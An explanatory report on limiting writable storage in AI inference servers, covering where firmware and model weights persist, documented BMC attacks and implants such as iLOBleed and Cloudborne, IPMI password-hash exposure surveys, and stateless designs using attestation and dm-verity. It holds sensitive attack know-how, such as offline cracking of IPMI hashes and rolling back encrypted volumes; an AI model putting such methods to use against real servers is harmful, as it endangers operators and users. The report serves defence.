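# Limiting writable storage in AI inference hardware: what it does against persistent malware and altered weights

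## What can be written to in an AI inference server?

An AI inference server is a computer that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. Companies that offer chat assistants and image generators run many of them in data centres. Each server usually has one or two ordinary processors and several accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who can alter the weights can change the model's answers, and controlling the software around them makes it possible to read users' requests or copy the model.

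Part of a server's memory is volatile, so it empties when the power goes off. The rest is persistent and keeps its contents, as a disk, a flash chip or a fuse does. An attacker who has broken in would like to leave something in the persistent part, because then a restart does not remove their access. Security engineers call this ability to survive a restart persistence. Limiting writable storage is one defence against this. If the server had no writable persistent storage, or if nothing an attacker wrote there could take effect, a restart would return it to a known state.

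It is hard to say how much limiting writable storage helps in practice, because no published study seems to have measured it in working data centres. Vendors make claims about their own products, researchers have demonstrated particular attacks, and much of the rest is argument, which has to start from what an inference server can store and where.

### From the file to the answer

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server for training and inference, is a good example because NVIDIA documents its parts in detail. NVIDIA lists eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, two Intel Xeon processors with 2 TB of main memory, and ten solid-state disks. Two mirrored disks hold the operating system, and the other eight form a single cache of about 30 TB. The successor model, the DGX B300, also has separate boot and cache disks, according to NVIDIA's user guide (2025).

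A model begins as a file, typically on a storage system elsewhere in the data centre. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 GB.

The file reaches the DGX B200 through a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor, memory and storage. The server has two BlueField-3 DPUs, which ship with their own copies of the Ubuntu operating system. The DPU passes the file to the host processor, which runs the server's operating system. The host can keep a copy on the cache disks so that the next start does not have to wait for the network. It then reads the weights into main memory and passes them on to the accelerators' own memory, both of which are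 volatile.

When a request arrives, the host converts it into numbers and sends them to the accelerators, which combine these numbers with the weights, layer by layer, and send back the result. This arithmetic needs the weights in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for inference at this scale. If the weights file is encrypted on disk, it must therefore be decrypted before the model can run.

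Some of the copying uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write main memory without going through the host processor. DMA makes transfers faster, but a card under an attacker's control may be able to use it to change data in memory without the operating system's involvement, unless the server restricts which addresses the card can reach. BlueField-3 also supports transfers directly between the network and GPU memory.

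The server's board also holds a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), through which administrators control the machine remotely, for instance to switch it on or see its screen. The BMC can run when the rest of the server cannot. For example, a DGX B200 will not boot if fewer than three of its six power supplies work, but its BMC remains available.

This makes "restart" ambiguous. Rebooting the operating system does not reboot the BMC. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* gives a separate command for resetting it, and some chips switch to new firmware only after someone cuts the power to the whole machine. Malicious code in the BMC's volatile memory could therefore survive an ordinary server reboot without being written to persistent storage.

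### Where data stays without power

Besides its disks, an AI inference server has writable storage that holds firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has 25 entries for firmware and similar stored data, although some are for alternative models of the same part. The entries cover the BMC, the motherboard, the power supplies, the switches that connect the chips, every model of disk and the GPUs. An earlier release, *Version 25.02.5*, also had entries for the network cards and the DPUs.

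The table groups these places by what an attacker, or someone cleaning the server, would find there. Sizes come from NVIDIA's documents where available. The two marked "Dell" come from Dell's *Statement of Volatility*, a 2021 inventory of the memory chips in the PowerEdge XE8545, an older GPU server.

| Place | What it keeps | Who can normally write to it | Does reinstalling the operating system clear it? | Does replacing the disks clear it? |
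|---|---|---|---|---|
| System disks | Operating system, settings, logs (2 × 1.92 TB) | The operating system; anyone with administrator rights | Yes | Yes, if both mirrored disks go at once |
| Local weight cache | Copies of model files (8 × 3.84 TB) | The operating system and the programs that fetch models | Depends on the installer's settings | Yes |
| Disk-controller firmware | The program that runs a disk or a group of disks | Administrators, with the maker's update tool | No | Yes for a controller inside the disk, no for a separate controller card |
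| Motherboard firmware | Start-up code and settings (32 MB, Dell) | The firmware updater, through the host or the BMC | No | No |
| BMC flash | The BMC's own software (8 GB, Dell) | The BMC; administrators over the management network | No | No |
| Accelerator firmware | Start-up and control code for the GPUs and their links | Administrators, with NVIDIA's update package | No | No |
| DPU flash and storage | Firmware, a second operating system, logs (a 40 GB chip and a 128 GB disk per card) | The DPU's operating system and its administrators | No | No, the storage is on the card |
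| Security-chip memory | Encryption keys, the chip's own firmware | The operating system, through the chip's commands; the firmware updater | No | No |
| Fuses | Key fingerprints and permanent settings | The manufacturer, once per fuse | No | No |

Most of the "no" answers are inferred from where the storage sits rather than tested. For an older version of its server software, NVIDIA warns that reimaging erases all data on the operating-system drives. The secure-deletion procedure in NVIDIA's *Security*, a chapter of the DGX B200 manual, likewise covers only the solid-state disks. Neither procedure erases flash chips elsewhere in the machine.

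Reinstalling the operating system does not always erase every disk. For the DGX-1, a much older server, NVIDIA offered an installation option that left the cache disks unformatted, for users who wanted to keep their data. An administrator who used such an option after a break-in would get a clean operating system but keep the attacker's altered copy of the model. Replacing only one of the two mirrored system disks would not remove the attacker's changes either, because the server rebuilds the new disk from the surviving one.

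Dell's inventory lists whether user programs or the operating system can write to each chip in normal operation. It says they cannot write to the motherboard firmware or the BMC. However, a later column shows that the processor can reach the motherboard firmware chip and that software protects it from writing, so a flaw in that software could make the chip writable. The inventory lists the built-in network chip's flash and the power supply controllers as writable. The recovery copy of the motherboard firmware, which an administrator would use after an attack, has no write protection against the BMC. Dell's entries are terse, so a signature check elsewhere may cover some of these gaps.

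Administrators can write firmware remotely. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes updates over the BMC's network interface, and NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* does the same for the separate BMC on some DPUs. This remote access is probably a large part of why NVIDIA recommends a dedicated management network with a firewall for the BMC port.

Clearing the chips takes a different procedure for almost every row. According to NVIDIA, loading a new start-up image onto a DPU automatically overwrites its 40 GB chip. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* prescribes an erasing program for the motherboard firmware on one of its boards. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* calls for a hardware programmer for a small logic chip on one of its servers, and someone has to connect the programmer to the chip. In the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a replaceable module,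 so an operator who distrusts it can at least replace it.

An 800 GB model will not fit in a 32 MB flash chip or in the BMC's 8 GB, so a complete altered copy of a large model can persist only on the disks or in the network store. But a malicious program can be small enough to fit in the storage listed in almost any row above the fuses, and if it runs early enough, it could alter the weights as they load.

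### Entry, running code, persistence, effect

An attack on such a server has four stages. Entry is how the attacker gets in, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software that receives requests. Running code means executing the attacker's instructions on one of the server's processors. Persistence means that some part of the attack survives a restart or a reinstallation. Effect is the harm done, such as stolen weights, leaked requests or manipulated answers. Limits on writable storage act mainly on persistence. They do little to stop someone from getting in, and an attacker who needs ten minutes to copy the weights may not need the attack to survive a reboot.

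The stages can also occur separately. For example, an attacker could log in with an administrator's stolen password, replace the model file on the cache disks with an altered one and log out. No malicious program would remain for a virus scanner to find, but after every restart the operator's own genuine software would load the altered weights and use them to serve users.

An attacker could also leave the weights alone and hide a small program in the BMC's flash. The model file would be unchanged and the model would answer normally, so checking the weights would miss the program. But it would restart whenever the BMC resets and give the attacker a way back in. An operator who wants to rule out both cases has to deal with small chips like the BMC's flash as well as the large weight files.

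### How a server can check what it stores

A hash is a short number that an algorithm computes from a file of any length. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and for modern algorithms nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A server can therefore check an 800 GB model against a 32-byte reference hash, as long as the attacker cannot also change the reference.

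A digital signature authenticates the reference hash. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. The signature doesn't show that the file is safe or up to date, and an old version with known flaws still has a valid signature.

NVIDIA says its Secure Flash feature keeps unsigned firmware off the DGX B200. A signature check can also work for weights. In an article for Semiconductor Engineering, the chip-security vendor Rambus describes an accelerator board that reads a model from flash, decrypts it, computes its hash and loads it only if the hash matches the signed one. Rambus sells the parts for this design, and the article reports no test of it.

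With secure boot, each stage of start-up runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how this works on BlueField DPUs, where the first code to run is in memory that can't be rewritten. This code checks a public key against a hash stored in fuses, then uses the key to verify the first program from flash, which in turn verifies the next program.

The unchangeable code is the root of trust here. All the other checks start from it and nothing checks it, so everyone has to assume it is correct, and designers try to keep it small. The DGX B200 has separate root-of-trust chips for the BMC, the motherboard firmware and the GPU tray. NVIDIA lists the firmware on all of them as updatable, so the unchangeable code must be only part of what each chip runs.

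A chain of this kind can also have a setting that disables it. An NVIDIA team that examined BMC firmware showed, on real firmware, that write access to a flash chip was enough to change stored settings and disable Secure Boot. This is a good reason to ask where any check stores its settings.

Attestation lets someone outside the machine check which software it has started. The hardware signs a statement identifying that software, and the remote party can compare the hashes in it with the expected ones before sending anything valuable. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an inference setup in which the model file stays encrypted and a separate service releases the key only after the server's hardware and software have passed the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that attestation is reliable only if the hardware's private signing key has not leaked. An attacker who had that key could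 forge the statement.

### Remove it, lock it or check it

"Restricting writable storage" can mean removing the storage, making it read-only, or checking its contents before use. Removal works for disks, but a motherboard or BMC needs start-up code from somewhere, so the practical choice for most firmware is to make it read-only or check it. Making storage read-only can go as far as building the weights into the chip's wiring.

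An attacker might want to replace the model file on the cache disks. If the operator has removed the disks, the server fetches the model over the network at every start, so the attacker has to change the copy in the network store or alter the weights in memory, where the change lasts only until the next load. If the disks are read-only, the attacker can't overwrite the file, but the operator can't update it either until someone unlocks the disks, and the person who can unlock them becomes the next target. If the server checks the file's signature, the attacker can overwrite the file, but the server won't load it. This puts the server out of service, but no user receives an answer from the altered model. The check doesn't detect changes the attacker made before the publisher signed the file.

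## Does malicious code survive in server firmware?

Removing, locking or checking firmware storage is only worth the trouble if attackers can hide code there and sometimes do. Researchers have shown several times that it is possible. There is much less evidence of real attackers doing it, and nearly all of it concerns the baseboard management controller (BMC).

The strongest evidence is malicious code recovered from a victim's firmware. If a government agency confirms that attackers are using a flaw, the attackers evidently want this kind of access, but they may not have left anything behind. If researchers alter the firmware on a machine they own or rent, they show that the attack works.

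Many of the findings come from companies that sell firmware security or network scanning. They may well be right about the technical details, but they have a reason to overstate the danger, so confirmation from someone who doesn't sell such products is stronger evidence.

### What researchers have shown

Researchers have been breaking into BMCs for years. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 Black Hat conference paper, examined the most popular BMCs from the leading vendors and reported three critical flaws that allowed remote compromise. In 2023, the NVIDIA team that had disabled Secure Boot through stored settings presented 18 flaws in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits to test how much harm the flaws could do. NVIDIA sells servers that contain BMCs, so it gains little from exaggerating their weaknesses.

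The best-known test of whether an attacker who gets into a BMC can stay there took place in a bare-metal cloud, where a provider rents out whole physical servers instead of virtual machines. Each customer controls the entire machine, and when they leave, the provider cleans it and rents it to someone else. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* names CoreWeave, Lambda and several other AI cloud companies that promote bare metal for its performance, so the test is relevant to inference servers too.

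In 2019, researchers at Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, flipped a single bit in the BMC's firmware and added a BMC user account. They returned the server and later rented the same machine again. The extra account was gone, but the flipped bit was still there, because IBM's cleaning procedure had reset the list of users without rewriting the firmware. Eclypsium called this problem Cloudborne.

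IBM responded that it would load factory firmware onto every BMC before renting the server out again, even if the BMC already reported the current version, and that it would erase the BMC's logs and replace its passwords. IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

The researchers showed that altered firmware could pass from one customer to the next, as malware would need to. They flipped only one harmless bit, so they did not show malware running for the next customer. They tested one provider, which has since changed its practice. Eclypsium now says that cloud providers "may" fail to rewrite BMC firmware between customers, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many fail to. A working signature check would have rejected the altered firmware, although researchers have since found ways around such checks on Supermicro boards.

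### A flaw that attackers have used

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. It lets an attacker bypass the login over the network and take control of the BMC. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and it has a severity score of 10 out of 10.

On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Goodin (2025) reported CISA's warning the next day in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. Eclypsium found the flaw and profits from interest in it, but CISA has nothing to sell, so its listing provides independent confirmation of a kind that Cloudborne lacks.

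Still, the listing is evidence of break-ins and gives little information about whether malicious code persisted. Someone who controls a BMC can normally install new firmware on it, so the attackers may have had the chance to leave an implant. But they could also have used the BMC to switch servers off or get into the operating system without leaving one.

CISA's listing also came long after attackers had started using BMCs. In his Black Hat talk *Lights Out*, security researcher HD Moore (2026) traces this history from a July 2013 US government alert about BMC login weaknesses. By 2018, a ransomware group called JungleSec was getting into servers through their BMCs.

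### An implant on real servers

The clearest field case is iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in HPE servers and reported in 2021. It was in the firmware of iLO 4, the fourth generation of HPE's "Integrated Lights-Out" BMC. Moore dates its presence to about 2020, so it probably went unreported for about a year.

Amnpardaz found that the implant could erase the server's disks on command. An attacker with control of the operating system could do this without the implant, but a program stored on the disks would erase itself along with everything else. Because the implant is in the BMC, the server's management chip, it would survive and could erase the disks again after the owner reinstalled the server.

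iLOBleed also resisted firmware updates. To update a BMC, an administrator usually sends the new firmware to the BMC, and the software already running there writes it to flash. If that software is malicious, it can skip the writing and report that the update succeeded. iLOBleed did this, pretending to upgrade while staying where it was. The administrator would then have seen a new version number on a BMC that was still running the attacker's code.

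This is a problem for any cleaning procedure that relies on the BMC's own software. Checking the version number the BMC reports does not help, because the report comes from the software under suspicion. The administrator would have to write to the flash chip without going through the BMC, or rely on a check that starts from code the attacker cannot change.

The details come mainly from Amnpardaz, which sells antivirus software, so a second full analysis by someone else would make the case stronger. The product involved, iLO 4, is old but still in use. Moore's data from corporate networks include 7,816 iLO 4 controllers that released a password hash for an administrator account.

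### How many BMCs can attackers reach?

Two surveys from 2026 measured how many BMCs are open to attack through IPMI, a protocol for managing servers over a network. Version 2.0, which dates from 2004, has a weakness in its login procedure. When someone tries to log in, the BMC sends back a code computed from the account's password and some values that both sides know, before that person has proved they know the password. An attacker can therefore request the code once, disconnect, and test guesses on their own computer until one produces the same code, without causing any failed logins on the BMC.

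Researchers disclosed this weakness in 2013. Dell says there is no patch because the problem lies in the IPMI specification (The Hacker News, *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*, 2026). Administrators can switch IPMI off on some machines or block it at the network edge.

The Israeli security company Lava carried out one of the surveys using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. On 6 May 2026 it counted 36,872 reachable addresses running IPMI, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. Of the total, 24,650 (67%) released password-derived data before login. For 6,240 of these, the data matched a weak password with an empty username. For another 2,340, a named account such as "ADMIN" had a password from a public list. BTW Media points out that Lava counted addresses at one moment, not servers, data centres or customers.

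Even a unique factory password may not help much. Supermicro gives each server a different one, but it always consists of ten capital letters. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour. Lava then recovered the passwords of two current Supermicro machines at a US company that rents out GPU servers and allows security testing. The researchers did not log in, and the company closed the exposure after they reported it. Two machines are too few to establish how common the problem is among GPU servers, but it isn't limited to old equipment.

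runZero's survey was broader. The company sells software for finding devices on networks and now belongs to the security company Dragos. Moore, its co-founder, started with 170,869 addresses from Shodan searches and probed 63 network ports on each. Of these addresses, 126,151 answered. He identified 83,659 of them as BMCs, while another 27,796 were probably decoys that defenders had set up to attract attackers. IPMI was running on 40,634 of the hosts, and 24,129 of those released password-derived data.

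Moore also looked for new flaws. His project collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, used language models heavily in the analysis, and produced 123 confirmed findings in 35 draft advisories. However, it tested only nine physical servers, so many of the findings were probably confirmed only in emulated firmware or by reading the code. Outsiders cannot check most of them yet because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withholds technical details until vendors have had time to respond.

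A second version of Moore's *Lights Out*, presented at the DEF CON conference, estimates the share of controllers an attacker could easily take over. Including the new flaws raised that share from 12% to 30% on internal networks and from 8% to 21% on the public internet. He counted controllers with default or weak passwords, login bypasses that lead to control, or flaws that let an attacker run code. He left out controllers that only release password-derived data, which an attacker would have to crack first.

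The internal figures come from an anonymised sample of runZero's customers, who may not be typical. Moore kept the decoys in the total when he calculated shares for the public internet, which he gives as one reason the internal rates are higher.

### Why do the totals differ?

Reports of runZero's work give several other totals. Sean Michael Kerner's Network World article on the DEF CON talk gives roughly 51,000 devices, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000, and runZero's announcement for the talks, *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, mentions a scan of more than 140,000. Most of the differences come from what each number includes.

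| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 36,872 | Addresses running IPMI on 6 May 2026 | Lava's survey, in The Hacker News |
| 40,634 | Hosts running IPMI in runZero's scan | Moore, Black Hat |
| About 51,000 | Devices running IPMI, from Shodan and a separate internet-wide scan | Kerner |
| 83,659 | BMCs, whichever protocol they use | Moore, Black Hat |
| 86,000 | Internet-exposed BMCs | TechRadar |
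| 126,151 | All hosts that answered, including decoys, serial consoles and power units | Moore, Black Hat |
| Over 140,000 | Devices in the scan, as announced before the talk | runZero |

The lower totals count only IPMI, while the higher ones also include controllers managed through a web page or Redfish, a newer protocol. Kerner's figure is higher than Moore's 40,634, probably because the separate scan found controllers that the Shodan searches had missed. TechRadar's 86,000 is close enough to Moore's 83,659 that it may come from an earlier or later run of the same scan.

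Lava and runZero agree much more closely on how many controllers release password-derived data. Lava found 24,650 and runZero 24,129, a difference of about 2%. This is reassuring, but both companies got their addresses from Shodan, so they could have missed the same machines.

Kerner writes that exposure has worsened since the first research in 2013. Attackers do seem able to break in more easily, since the new flaws Moore describes open controllers that were previously harder to enter. But fewer controllers are probably exposed now. Moore cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers running IPMI, around twice the largest recent IPMI count.

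### Exposure is not infection

A controller with a weak password is easy to enter, but none of these surveys checked whether anyone had changed the firmware, so they did not count implants. Lava found one sign of an intruder, an iLO 4 login page with a ransom note for 0.3 bitcoin. In the note, the attacker claimed to have encrypted the server's data, which nobody has confirmed. The intruder had clearly reached the BMC, but changing a notice on its login page does not require new firmware.

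The surveys also don't cover attackers already inside the server. Many servers have an internal channel between the operating system and the BMC, and Moore warns that it often requires no BMC password. Someone with administrator rights on the operating system can use it to create BMC accounts or install BMC firmware. An attacker who got in through a flaw in the inference software could therefore reach the BMC even if the management port were on a well-protected network. Moore recommends disabling the channel.

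There seems to be no public report of an implant found in an accelerator or DPU in the field. This is only weak evidence that none exists. iLOBleed apparently went unreported for about a year in a widely used product, and an implant in a less familiar chip could stay hidden for longer.

Attackers may have a way in through NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU in the DGX B200 and one of the products Moore studied. Kerner reports that BlueField uses OpenBMC, open-source BMC firmware with a flaw that lets an attacker log in as any user. runZero disclosed its OpenBMC findings on 15 September 2026 in *Lights Out*, a post by todb (2026). An attacker who logged in would still have to install an implant, and it is unclear whether this flaw would let them install firmware that passes the DPU's own start-up checks.

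A compromised component could also attack the BMC. Moore describes an internal management network that links the BMC to network cards, power supplies and GPU boards. The BMC queries each part for a description of itself but does not verify which device is responding, so a counterfeit part or one with altered firmware could send it malicious data. The BMC's flash may therefore not be the only place that needs cleaning.

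### What would removing the disks have changed?

In the Cloudborne test, the flipped bit was in the BMC's flash, so IBM would have passed the altered firmware to the next customer even if it had removed every disk.

An attacker who uses CVE-2024-54085 enters over the network, so removing the server's disks would not prevent the break-in. It would leave the attacker less to steal or destroy, because the server would hold no local copies of the model files. But the attacker could still switch the server off, open its console or install new BMC firmware. The controllers in the Lava and runZero surveys would be just as easy to enter, although a ransom demand would be less threatening if the server had no local data to encrypt.

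iLOBleed is the case where removing the disks would have helped most. The implant would have survived in the BMC, but its disk-erasing function would have had nothing to erase. An attacker could write a different implant for such a server, though. A BMC can present the server with a virtual disk to start from, and Moore notes that iLO 4 can also read and write part of the host's main memory. A server without disks has to get its operating system from somewhere else at every start, and an implant in the BMC could use that moment to supply the attacker's version.

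## How can a server run a model without a writable disk?

A server without disks has to load its operating system and model from somewhere else, so removing the disks helps only if something the attacker doesn't control checks what the server loads. Engineers call a server stateless if it starts from a fixed image and keeps no local changes after a restart.

Three published designs come close to running a model without a writable disk. One is from Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private inference. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes another, a reference design that NVIDIA's customers can build on. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the third in 2024, a service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop.

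Tinfoil and NVIDIA both use confidential virtual machines. Whoever runs the host computer can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but the processor encrypts the memory of a confidential one to prevent this. Nearly all the information about the three designs comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can check part of it because Tinfoil publishes its security-critical code and Apple publishes its software images.

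### From power-on to shutdown

The designs differ in detail, but a stateless start goes roughly like this:

1. The server fetches a fixed image over the network or reads it from a disk that it treats as read-only. The image contains the operating system, the drivers and the inference software, but no secrets.
2. The hardware measures the image, which means that it records hashes of the software as the machine starts.
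3. The server sends these hashes, in a signed attestation statement, to a key service on another machine.
4. The key service compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. If they match, it sends back the key that decrypts the model.
5. The server reads the encrypted weights, decrypts them and loads them into the accelerators' memory.
6. While it answers requests, the server puts temporary files on a RAM disk, a part of main memory that programs can use like a disk.
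7. At shutdown the weights, the key, the temporary files and any malicious program in memory disappear.

The key in step 4 travels through the host, which an attacker may control. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the server therefore creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed statement. The key service encrypts its reply with that public key, so only the software it has just checked can read it.

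The key that decrypts the model's weights has to be kept somewhere while the inference server is off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without breaking into an inference server. A key service on the model owner's own machine avoids that risk, but building it securely and checking attestation statements correctly is difficult. The key service could also run inside the confidential environment, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Without persistent storage, though, that environment would lose the key at shutdown, so at least one copy of it would always have to be running.

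An attacker could also add malicious code to the approved image before any server loads it. They wouldn't need persistence on the server, because every server that uses the image would load their code again at each restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the system that builds the image "an extremely fruitful target". One of their remedies is a reproducible build, in which several parties build the image separately from the same source code and compare the results. This would expose code added during one party's build, but not a malicious change in the shared source code, which would appear in all the copies.

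A restart also erases some useful data. A language model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every reply. An article published by SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes recomputing this cache for every request as impractical. A stateless server can keep the cache in memory between requests, but after a restart it has to recompute the cache for each conversation that continues.

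### No disk, a read-only disk or a disk with a short-lived key

An operator can make a server forget its changes in three ways. Malicious firmware can survive in all of them.

| Form | What an intruder on the running server can write to | What survives a restart | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local disk | Memory | Nothing outside the firmware | Every start needs the network and a full transfer of the weights |
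| Disk mounted read-only | Memory, and the disk if the intruder gets around the setting | Any change that got around the setting | To change one file, the operator has to release a new image |
| Encrypted disk whose key the server discards | Memory and the disk | Scrambled data that nobody can decrypt | The server has to refill the disk after each restart |

When a disk is mounted read-only, the operating system lets programs read its files but rejects attempts to change them. Because this is a software setting, an intruder with administrator rights can often reverse it, and whoever runs the host of a virtual machine can change the disk from outside. The setting therefore protects well against mistakes and ordinary programs, but only weakly against a capable attacker unless the server also checks what it reads.

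A server can also encrypt its writable storage with a key that it discards at every restart. An intruder's files stay on the flash chips after the restart, but the new key can't decrypt them. Apple uses this method for its servers' data volume, the part of storage that programs can write to. A security chip, the Secure Enclave, chooses a random key for the volume at every reboot and never stores it. Until the security chip itself reboots, the old key still works and the intruder's files remain readable.

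An operator can combine the three forms and might well keep the software and weights on a read-only disk and everything else in memory.

### Checking a terabyte against 32 bytes

If a server hashes the whole weights file and then reads it again to load it, someone who controls the host could change the file between the two reads. Tinfoil gives this reason for not relying on a one-time signature check. It instead uses dm-verity, a part of Linux that checks each piece of data whenever a program reads it from the disk. Android phones have used dm-verity for years to protect their system software.

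dm-verity treats the disk as a long row of blocks, typically 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each. Before anyone uses the disk, a tool computes a hash of every block. With the common SHA-256 algorithm a hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fit into one block. The tool packs the hashes into blocks of their own, hashes those blocks, packs the new hashes into further blocks, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of this last block is the root hash, and it depends on every byte of the disk.

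For 1 TB of weights (10¹² bytes), the tree has four levels of hash blocks:

| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 244,140,625 | 1 TB |
| Hashes of the weight blocks | 1,907,349 | 7.8 GB |
| Second level of hashes | 14,902 | 61 MB |
| Third level of hashes | 117 | 0.5 MB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KiB |

The hash blocks total about 7.9 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% on real models. The root hash is 32 bytes.

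Suppose an attacker changes one weight in block 100,000,000. When the inference software tries to read that block, Linux computes its hash and compares it with the stored hash, which is in block 781,250 of the first hash level. The hashes differ, so Linux returns an error instead of the data.

The attacker could also replace the stored hash with the correct one for the altered weights. But this changes block 781,250, whose hash is in block 6,103 of the second level. Correcting that hash changes block 6,103, so the attacker also has to correct block 47 of the third level, and then the top block. The top block then no longer matches the root hash that the server received at start-up, so the attacker would have to replace the root hash as well to avoid detection.

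In the worst case, reading one block of weights takes five hash computations. It usually takes much less computation, because Linux can keep hash blocks in memory after checking them, and one first-level hash block covers 512 KiB of weights.

This protection depends on the root hash. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, nothing else authenticates the data, so someone who can replace the hash can replace the whole model. A server that read the root hash from the same unprotected disk as the weights would gain almost no protection.

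The protection dm-verity gives also depends on its settings. One option logs altered blocks but still returns them, which helps with finding faults but doesn't stop an attacker. Another checks each data block only the first time the server reads it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects changes made while the disk was offline but misses changes made while the server is running. An operator who checks attestation should therefore make sure it covers these settings.

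Like other checks, dm-verity can't keep the server available. Its optional error correction can repair damaged blocks, but not if someone overwrites enough of the disk.

### How does attestation cover weights that load later?

The processor measures a confidential virtual machine as it starts. The weights load afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover their contents. Without a further step, a server could pass attestation with the right software and then load an altered model.

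Tinfoil solves this by linking the expected root hash to the processor's measurement. A public configuration file lists the root hash of the weights. The hash of this file is part of the kernel command line, a short list of settings that the core of the operating system receives at start-up, and the processor measures that command line. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the processor first measures the firmware and the operating system's core. The start-up software then checks the configuration file against the measured hash, and dm-verity checks the weights against the root hash in that file. Changing one weight would require a new root hash, which would change the configuration file, the command line and the signed statement.

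The start-up software also checks each GPU's attestation and stops if any GPU fails. Before sending a request, a customer's software compares the signed statement with the measurements in a public log. Tinfoil can add entries to this log but can't secretly remove them. For a public model, anyone can download the same version, build the disk image with Tinfoil's open-source tool and see whether the root hash matches. For a private model, customers can confirm that the weights haven't changed since last time, but they can't check what the weights are.

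NVIDIA's design relies more on encryption. The image for its confidential virtual machine contains the inference server, the attestation and start-up software, some GPU libraries and little else, and administrators cannot log in to it. The weights stay encrypted outside the virtual machine. If anyone changes the drivers, the inference server or a relevant setting, the virtual machine's measurement changes, and the key service withholds the decryption key until someone approves the new measurement.

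NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives more detail on how the key reaches a container, a package of software with everything it needs to run:

- A small program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs and sends it to the key service.
- The key service passes the evidence to a separate attestation service, which compares it with known-good measurements. This service may in turn ask NVIDIA or Intel to verify their own hardware.
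- If everything matches, the program receives a token, which it exchanges for the model's key.

This makes the inference server depend on many outside services, which have to be both correct and available. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* counts the key service's configuration among the things the operator has to trust. An attacker who could add their own image to the known-good measurements would get the key without forging anything. A stateless server that restarted while one of the services was offline couldn't load its model.

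Encryption keeps the weights secret, but not every form detects changes to them, so NVIDIA's container design fetches images that are signed as well as encrypted. Apple's servers protect their software and models the same way the Mac protects its system volume. Apple describes this protection as a tree of hashes with a single "seal" at the top, much like dm-verity's root hash.

### The parts that remain writable

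Some customers want to keep documents, settings or conversations after a restart, so Tinfoil lets them add persistent encrypted volumes to their containers. A volume becomes writable only after the virtual machine receives a key that the customer holds. The host can't read the volume or forge new contents without being detected.

The host can, however, restore an older copy. Suppose a customer keeps a list of blocked users on such a volume. An attacker who controls the host copies the encrypted volume on Monday, the customer blocks an account on Tuesday, and the attacker restores Monday's copy on Wednesday. The old copy is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and passes the integrity check, and the blocked account works again. This is a replay attack, and Tinfoil acknowledges in its documentation that the volumes have no protection against it.

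dm-verity can't fix this, because every legitimate write would change the root hash. The server would need to know which root hash was the latest, and a server that forgets everything at shutdown can't know this by itself. The customer could keep a version number on another machine and compare it at every start, but then the other machine needs persistent storage that an attacker can't roll back.

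Replay could affect the model too. If a customer stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a fixed model, on a writable volume, an attacker could replace it with an older one that has a known problem. The signed statement wouldn't show the swap, because Tinfoil leaves these volumes out of the measurement.

NVIDIA's design also lets the virtual machine write weights to its own encrypted storage if the operator's policy allows it. The virtual machine cleans up temporary readable files at shutdown, but it can't do so if the power fails suddenly, which could leave files that someone can read later. It is safer to keep these files in memory or encrypt them with a key that is lost when the power goes off.

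A writable volume gives an attacker a place to plant files. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that a researcher at Sentry Security found this weakness in Apple's servers. The first program to run on a server did not properly check where it unpacked files from a software archive, so a malicious archive could place files on the data volume. One such file could make the server send its logs to an outside address, including metadata such as the length of users' requests.

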